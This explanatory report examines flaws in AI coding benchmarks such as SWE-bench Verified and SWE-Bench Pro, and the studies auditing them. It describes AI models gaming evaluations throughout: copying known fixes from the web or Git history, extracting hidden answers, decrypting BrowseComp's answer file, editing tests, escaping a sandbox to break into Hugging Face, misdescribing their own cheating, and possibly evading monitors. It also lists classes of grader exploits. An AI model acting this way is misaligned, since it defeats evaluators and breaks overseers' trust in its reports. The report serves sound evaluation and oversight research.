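To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the strict requirements in the flagged SWE-bench Verified tests. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the old tests, 61% passed the new ones. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had Claude loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed.

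The comparison supports the claim that many flagged tests had rejected good work, though 61% is an upper estimate. One loosened test accepts any absolute file path containing the word "pylint", including wrong ones. Claude was also both a judge and the editor of the tests, so the results partly reflect Claude's own judgment. If all these patches counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

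False passes raise a score and false rejections lower it, so the total can be roughly right even when many individual grades are wrong. Rankings are more sensitive to these errors. All 30 submissions changed places under the stronger tests, and 28 would change places under the looser ones.

Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, reported both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an automated judge examined patches for 30 randomly chosen tasks and found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve has an interest in this result, and *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. However, most of the models that passed those tasks had ignored the unstated requirement,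 so the flaw may not have changed their grades.

### What people and automated checks missed

Three developers approved each task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when models could solve only about a third of the set. Later reviewers knew where to look for faults because they could see which tasks a much stronger model kept failing. People also missed many faults in SWE-Bench Pro, even though Scale AI's annotators wrote its requirements with the tests in mind.

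The agents in OpenAI's July audit were worse than the engineers at noticing tests that check too little. The agents named low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. This may be because a wrongly rejected patch leaves an error message to investigate, while a wrongly accepted patch looks like any other success.

The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the initial filter flagged, so the other 445 had no human review in this audit. Both groups worked from the same flagged list, so both estimates leave out any broken tasks among those 445. The engineers judged each task before reading the automated analysis, which limits its influence on their verdicts but can't correct for the shared list.

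In October 2026 Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it, which is the closest Scale AI has come to a reply. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. This does not mean that 66% were broken in OpenAI's sense, because 228 of the repairs changed only the grading files or added a fact about the computer environment.

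Two kinds of check each flagged tasks that the other missed. In the first, an AI agent compared the instructions with the tests and the original fixes, and a person reviewed its flags. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, the team ran four combinations of models and harnesses on every task, and an automated judge decided whether each failure was the model's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had missed. In one, the instructions led models to report an app's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

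Engineers then checked every flag. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because an agent had wrongly said the instructions gave away the solution. Whenever they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. But a final review found 94 more tasks whose instructions left out something the tests required, most of which neither audit had flagged.

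Some of the human-written requirements were also too detailed. In trying to tell models everything the tests would check, some annotators described the original fix almost line by line, which left the model little to work out. Dan and colleagues list this as the main defect in 22 tasks. Requirements that are too vague are also a problem, because they make good fixes fail.

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version, failing four. This suggests that many of the remaining failures on the old version came from flaws in the benchmark, because several models could solve a task once its instructions were complete. No model had passed the "Sample.app" task before the repair, but all five systems tested afterwards did.

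Claude Opus 5's score may still be somewhat inflated. The team had used its failures, along with those of other models, to find bad tasks, so they were more likely to find flaws that affected it. The models may also have memorised the original fixes, which are older than the models. With scores this high, the full set can barely separate the best models, and Dan and colleagues suggest using it as a regression test for coding agents.

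### OpenAI as auditor and contestant

OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it audited, and its competitor Anthropic was ahead on both. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's documentation listed GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, almost 22 points behind Claude Fable 5. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the July audit the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

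Dropping SWE-Bench Pro could help OpenAI. In June, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had replaced it with DeepSWE in an index of coding agents because some agents had copied fixes from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that the change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

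None of this makes the audit wrong. OpenAI had helped build SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so it was criticising its own choices. Aggarwal and Hu found a similar share of faulty SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a different method, and Scale AI's own engineers repaired or removed many of them. On the repaired version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, 2.5 points behind Claude Opus 5, although each model ran in its own developer's harness.

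### The case for an audit trail

Outsiders can't check how the audits affected particular models, because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a rule to prevent this, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

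Some developers already disclose a little of this. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-Bench Pro score in its announcement of GPT-5.5, and the research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A buyer who reads these warnings knows to be careful but not how far to adjust the score. With a list of the 82 flawed tasks, anyone could recalculate every model's score on the other 418 and see whether the models' ranking changed.

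OpenAI published all its reviewers' ratings with the 2024 filter, which let Aggarwal and Hu measure two years later how often their automated judges were right. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, went further. They reviewed reports that gave each suspect task a defect label, the evidence and, where possible, a proposed repair. They then released the accepted repairs as a new version, so readers can tell which set of tasks a score refers to.

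Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. For public benchmarks, the proposal would need to address a drawback of audit trails. A list of tests that accept incomplete fixes helps buyers discount those tests, but it also shows developers where points are easiest to gain. Maintainers can avoid this by repairing or removing the affected tasks before they publish the list.

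## Coding agents that look up the answer during the test

Repairing a benchmark's tests does not help if the agent can find the answers while it works. SWE-bench and its successors give agents tools for running commands, and some evaluators also give them internet access. The tasks use bugs that real projects have already fixed, so the fix is usually on GitHub. It may also be in the agent's own copy of the project, because some benchmark environments included the Git history (the record of changes to the code) from after the bug report.

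Looking up the known answer in this way during a test is called answer retrieval. Angulo and colleagues classify it as acquired contamination, and clean training data does not prevent it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the Git history.

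### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own coding model, Composer, measured how often coding agents look up the answer during a test. As Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the company collected 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. A second AI agent read the transcript of each run, including the model's commands, their results and any written reasoning. It judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer, without knowing whether the run had passed.

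The model found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and it took the fix from the Git history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed the tests.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness. This harness replaced the project's history with a single starting version and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

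| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4, very high effort | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

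The restrictions also changed the ranking. Cursor lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting for Multilingual, and Composer 2.5 fell from ninth in the standard harness to last in the strict one. Many adjacent entries differ by only a point or two, which is too little to rank them reliably with 300 tasks.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for programmers' business, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop in score on SWE-Bench Pro, a result the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

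Other researchers have found the same leak in the Git history. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, estimate that it raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on Multilingual before and after removing the later changes. None scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. The size of the effect depends on the setup. In Cursor's tests, which also blocked the web, Opus 4.7 lost only 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the effort setting. Jain notes that the model attempted retrieval more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

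SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from their environments, but Cursor had been using older copies that still contained them. Updating the copies prevents agents from finding answers in those changes, but not from finding fixes on the web.

### Why the score fell by only 14 points

Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by only 14.1 points, although 63% of its successes came from retrieval. The model passed about 637 of the 731 tasks in the standard harness. It retrieved the fix for about 401 of these and solved the other 236 without retrieval. If it could not have solved any of the 401 on its own, its score would have dropped to about 32%.

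In the strict harness, the model passed about 534 tasks. If those include all 236 that it had solved without retrieval, and none that it had failed before, the other 298 were among the 401 tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up. So the model could probably solve about three quarters of those 401 by itself.

Research agents show a similar pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, mainly studied an agent that answers medical questions by searching the web. The agent found pages containing both the question and the answer for almost a quarter of MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. When it found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. But the researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4% across six benchmarks, partly because the agent could already answer many of the leaked questions.

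The 14.1-point fall is only a rough estimate of how much retrieval contributed to Opus 4.8 Max's score. The strict harness also blocks documentation that a programmer would normally read, which could make the estimate too high. On the other hand, the model may have remembered some fixes from training, or got around the network block, which Jain describes as "best-effort". Some of the lost points may also come from SWE-Bench Pro's faulty tasks, which are easier to pass with the published fix.

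METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a more serious version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

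| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not do the task, which Cursor's results suggest is often wrong. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated removes much of the evidence about long tasks. Repeating the tasks after closing the loophole, as Cursor did, gives a better estimate but costs more.

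### Automated flags and human checks at CAISI

In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman divide the cheating it found into two categories. In solution contamination, which includes answer retrieval, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring code without doing the intended task. CAISI's *Background* explains that the centre judges cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood or intended.

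In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models read each transcript along with a rubric of known ways to cheat, the task's intended solution and the original grade. Each reviewer rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5. CAISI supplied the grade because its reviewers had trouble working out whether a run had succeeded, whereas Cursor withheld it from its auditor.

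The staff deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any use of internet search. They read the flagged transcripts, corrected the rubric and ran the reviewers again. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the staff used cases on which the reviewers disagreed to find unclear rules. People then confirmed every successful case of cheating that the centre reported.

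Confirmed answer retrieval was rare. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which models must find a secret string, at least 0.3% of transcripts showed a model succeeding with answers or walkthroughs from the web. On SWE-bench Verified, the figure for looking up newer code was 0.1%, or two runs by OpenAI's o3 out of about 2,490 by five models.

These rates are far below Cursor's 57%, but the two reviews covered different models and tasks. CAISI's newest models dated from 2025, and even in Cursor's review, Opus 4.6's score barely fell in the strict harness. Jain concludes that retrieval is more common among newer models, although the GPT models he tested did not show the same increase.

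CAISI's figures are also minimums, because human checking removes false alarms but can't recover cheating that the reviewer models missed. The transcripts came from evaluations run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts, so CAISI warns against treating the figures as firm claims about any model. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer on at least one task, and none succeeded.

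### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

To measure how much cheating reviewers miss, evaluators need runs in which they know the model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) produced such runs by having a language model make existing coding tasks impossible, changing their tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any agent that passes has broken the rules.

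ImpossibleBench contains two versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, altered so that no correct solution could pass. In the first version, a single test expects the wrong result, and in the second, the tests contradict each other. The benchmark excludes altered tasks that either the original fix or an empty patch could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test or returned different results for the same input on successive calls.

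These rates don't predict how often a model will cheat on solvable tasks, because the agents could read and edit the tests, received feedback after failed attempts and had no honest way to pass. Small changes in the setup also had large effects. When agents could end a run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for all models, but it lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

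Zhong and colleagues then used two Claude models to monitor the transcripts. On short programming problems, the monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one case, an agent's code contradicted its instructions, but the agent justified it as "backward compatibility" and the monitor accepted the explanation.

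A fix copied from the web is probably easier for a monitor to recognise than a misleading argument about code, because the transcript includes the command that downloaded the fix. Cursor's auditor may therefore have missed less than these monitors did. But Jain does not report how the auditor's verdicts compare with human ones, so the error in the 63% figure is unknown.

### Recognising the benchmark and attacking the grader

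BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure information online, so evaluators can't block web access. Its answers are public but encrypted. On two of its 1,266 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave up on ordinary searching, suspected that the question came from a benchmark, identified which one and decrypted the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It tried the same approach on 16 other tasks but ran into technical obstacles.

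Two tasks can change the score by at most 0.16 percentage points. But the file the model decrypted held the answers to every question, so a model that routinely used this method could score close to 100%. Anthropic did not class the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. It recommended that evaluators treat protecting a benchmark as an ongoing adversarial problem, since a safeguard that works at first may later fail.

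In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions.

Wang, Li and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, examined how far an agent could raise its score without doing any of the work. They built an auditing agent that looks for weaknesses in a benchmark and then tests whether they are enough to earn a high score. On nine of ten widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, it achieved almost perfect scores without solving a single task. It also identified 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sort into eight classes:

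| Class of flaw | General problem |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Reachable answers | The agent can get at the solutions |
| Execution of submitted code | The grader runs material that the agent controls |
| Instructions to the judge | An automated judge may obey text in the output |
| Weak text matching | The right words earn credit without the right answer |
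| Gaps in scoring logic | An output can meet the criteria without completing the task |
| Trust in untrusted results | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

The audit shows that these benchmarks were vulnerable, but not that the models on their leaderboards had exploited them. The Berkeley team set its auditing agent to find flaws, whereas a model under test is normally trying to complete the task.

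The team also had a second agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but the auditing agent then found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on those four and to zero on two, though a different auditor might still find attacks on those two. Benchmarks that run the agent and the grader in the same process were hard to repair because the weakness is part of their design.

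### What transcripts add and what they miss

Transcripts can show how a model passed a task, which scores do not record. By reading them, Cursor separated copied fixes from the model's own work, and CAISI found that some of its instructions were unclear or incomplete. SWE-bench publishes the transcripts of submissions to its leaderboard, so outsiders could later check which results had benefited from the Git history.

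Transcripts are least informative when a model remembers a fix from training, because it can write the fix straight into the code without looking anything up, and its transcript will look much like that of a model that worked the fix out. A transcript also can't show whether a model that copied a fix could have solved the task without it.

A model's own account of its behaviour is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to search for attempted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested had tried, and that GPT-5.4 had done so in 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models' written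 reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute treats its rates as minimums, and people also review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes.

Transcripts could become less informative if developers train models to avoid visible misbehaviour. METR warns that a future model with fewer detected problems might have learned to evade monitoring. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training can teach a model to conceal its intentions.

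### When searching is part of the job

Programmers search the web and read a project's history every day, so an agent that does the same may be working sensibly. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a bug that had returned after an earlier fix. The agent found the old fix in the project's history and made almost the same change. A good programmer would probably have checked the history first too. The researchers still classify this as a leak, and their standard harness removes the history.

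CAISI's answer to the objection is that a programmer with a new bug can't look up how somebody later fixed it. An agent that copies the later fix during a test therefore shows little about how it would handle an unsolved bug. Copying also gives it an advantage over a model that keeps to the intent of the task. This argument is strong for a company with private code, whose bugs have no published fixes, but weaker for one that mostly needs to apply known fixes to widely used software, where finding the right fix quickly is a useful skill.

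Blocking access can also keep agents from information they legitimately need. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access in its coding tests but acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages the agent may need. If an agent uses forbidden commands to read the history, the researchers mark the run as failed even if the patch passes. This enforces the rule but may understate the model's ability, for the same reason as METR's strictest calculation. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, it lets models install packages and visit approved sites because it had seen them use the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation.

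Jain advises evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure and to report what access the agent had. For bugs with public fixes, they could publish one score with unrestricted access and another with restricted access, so that buyers can use whichever is closer to their own work. For private code and bugs without public fixes, they could let agents search the web as programmers do.

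## METR's maintainer study: code that passes tests and fails human review

An agent can write a patch without copying, pass every test and still produce code that the project would reject. In an open-source project, a programmer submits a change as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, then merges it into the code or asks for revisions. Maintainers want code that works, that other programmers can read and that follows the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests check only whether the code works. METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, has twice compared test results with human review.

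### A small study in 2025

METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the original tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches and found none that a project could merge unchanged.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
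|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures in core functionality, the patches that passed had much the same faults as those that failed. The staff estimated that a programmer would need another 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed. METR had suspected a gap like this because developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, which don't cover documentation or readability.

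The study had only four passing patches, so it could show little more than that the problem existed. The reviewers were also not maintainers, and METR did not measure how many human patches they would have accepted.

### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

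The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them for a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and did not tell the maintainers who had written it. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated its progress towards a version they could merge. They often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

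Other research suggests that it matters whether reviewers know if a human or an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey of code reviewers, asked how readily people would accept code that had passed automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written code than human code, and 21 were more willing. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between two patches, both written by language models. Some then switched to the other patch when the experimenters attributed it to a human, though most ignored the attribution.

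The maintainers in METR's study may still have guessed which patches were written by AI, because the human patches are public and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. If they favoured patches they took to be human, the study overstates the gap between passing tests and passing human review.

### The gap before and after adjustment

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of attempts that maintainers would merge (standard error 2.2). But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a perfect set of patches might also have scored well below 100%. METR therefore divided each model's result by the human one:

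adjusted score = share of attempts accepted / share of human patches accepted.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. Test scores don't need this adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

The two gaps together imply the following averages for the five models.

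| Out of 100 attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 58 |
| Patches that maintainers accept | 23 |
| Accepted patches after the adjustment | 34 |

The maintainers rejected about three fifths of the patches that had passed, or about two fifths after the adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half.

The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. With 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 40% of human patches, so the gap is almost certainly real. But the published standard error understates the uncertainty in its size.

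The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation between projects may partly reflect how strict each reviewer was.

### What the adjustment assumes

Maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches even though their projects had already merged them, which shows how noisy expert review can be. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the adjusted results were similar.

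Maintainers also disagree in ordinary work. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), a study of the OpenStack and Qt software communities, describes a Qt patch that one reviewer approved with the highest score and another blocked with the lowest. They argued for five days about whether the patch should cover more, without agreeing. A month later, its author abandoned it and never submitted another patch to that project. METR can't say how often its own reviewers would have disagreed like this, because it split the scikit-learn patches between the two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones.

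Dividing by 68% assumes that every rejected human patch was good and that maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate. If a project's standards have risen since it merged the human patches, some of the rejections were justified, and the adjustment overstates the models' performance.

The adjustment also ignores bad patches that maintainers accept. If they accept a share f of the bad ones, the formula becomes

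share of good patches = (share accepted − f) / (0.68 − f).

When f is zero, this is METR's calculation. If f is 10%, a raw score of 34% becomes 41% instead of 50%. Reviewers do let flawed code through. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the changes studied, and many of the merged ones introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Not every warning is a real defect, so this doesn't give a value for f, but f is unlikely to be zero.

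METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, so its maintainer score combines automated tests with maintainer review. A good patch must pass both, and either can wrongly reject it. The adjustment corrects only for the maintainers' mistakes, because the human patches can't be used to measure how often the tests reject a different but valid solution.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

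METR asked for one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not properly resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** it damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** it is wordy, hard to maintain or out of keeping with the project's standards.

When a maintainer rejects a patch because its core functionality fails or because it breaks other code, that suggests a false pass, since SWE-bench's tests are supposed to catch both problems. If the maintainer is right, better tests could correct the error. The tests aren't meant to measure code quality, so a patch rejected on those grounds may still have passed correctly. That pass would mislead a buyer only if they took it to mean the code was ready to merge.

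Better tests would probably narrow the gap without closing it. About a fifth of previously passing patches failed the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote for SWE-bench Verified, while METR's maintainers rejected about two fifths even after the adjustment. The two samples cover different agents and projects, so the comparison is rough.

Stronger tests also introduce new errors. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) checked 60 Django patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Eight were correct. Seven of these had failed over a detail the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test was broken. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, three were wrong.

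Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also show differences between the models that don't appear in the test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at their core function. Claude Opus 4 improved little on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in maintainer approval, though more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains over Opus 4 came mostly from better code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so the two look about equal on test scores alone.

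### Whether approval rises more slowly

Adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When METR left out GPT-5, the one model that was not the best on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise weak.

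Even if the difference is real, newer models' passing patches may be no worse than older models'. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers always approved three fifths of passing patches after the adjustment, the maintainer score would rise by about 17 points a year, 11 fewer than the test score. That gap is close to the one METR found, so its results are consistent with a constant approval rate.

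METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the time a person needs for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but only about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks.

### One issue in 27, or most of the hard tasks

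METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch the tests had rejected. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). About two weeks before the study came out, OpenAI had reported that 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited were flawed. The two figures measure different things, though they seem to conflict.

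| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 31 failed patches from three projects | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently |
| How chosen | Left over from a pilot and a later check, not at random | By repeated failure |
| Question | Would a maintainer merge this patch? | Is the task flawed enough to make a correct solution fail? |
| Result | 1 of 27 issues | About 82 of 138 tasks |

A patch that fails a flawed task's tests can still be a bad patch. For example, the tests may require a particular function name, and a patch that uses another name may also have a real bug. OpenAI would count the task as flawed, and METR's maintainer would still reject the patch.

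METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI, which was concerned with whether solutions work. If the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, METR's check counts that rejection as correct. The maintainers accepted only about two fifths of the patches that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with working patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, one acceptance would suggest that there were two or three such patches.

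The difference in selection matters at least as much. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have flawed tests. If a weaker model failed 340 of the 500 tasks, including all 82 that OpenAI found flawed, only 24% of its failures would be on flawed tasks.

METR's sample of 27 issues is too small to estimate the benchmark's error rate precisely. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 19%. Epoch AI, which ran the models for METR's study, has called that rate "relatively low".

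METR's main result doesn't depend on the lowest estimate. Of every 100 attempts, about 42 failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those, the adjusted gap would still be about 12 points, down from 24.

### First drafts, missing tools and newer models

The models had one attempt at each task and no feedback. Human programmers usually revise a pull request after review, so METR compared the models' first drafts with finished human work. METR does not conclude that the models could not write code that maintainers would accept, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the code quality problems. For buyers, the result applies most directly to agents that don't revise their patches after review.

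The review also differed from ordinary work. The maintainers couldn't run the tests and formatting checks that normally accompany a pull request, because these no longer worked on the old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed automatic tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests. This helped the models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had often left tests out in 2025.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 24-point gap may no longer apply. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where it posts research updates, lists no repeat of the study with newer models.

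Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, come closest to testing this. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, they found no significant difference in quality using two programs that detect security, reliability and maintenance problems. The result was the same for two DeepSeek models. But these programs don't measure whether a patch suits a particular project, and judging that is a large part of what maintainers do.

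*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how often pull requests were merged in everyday work. A US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

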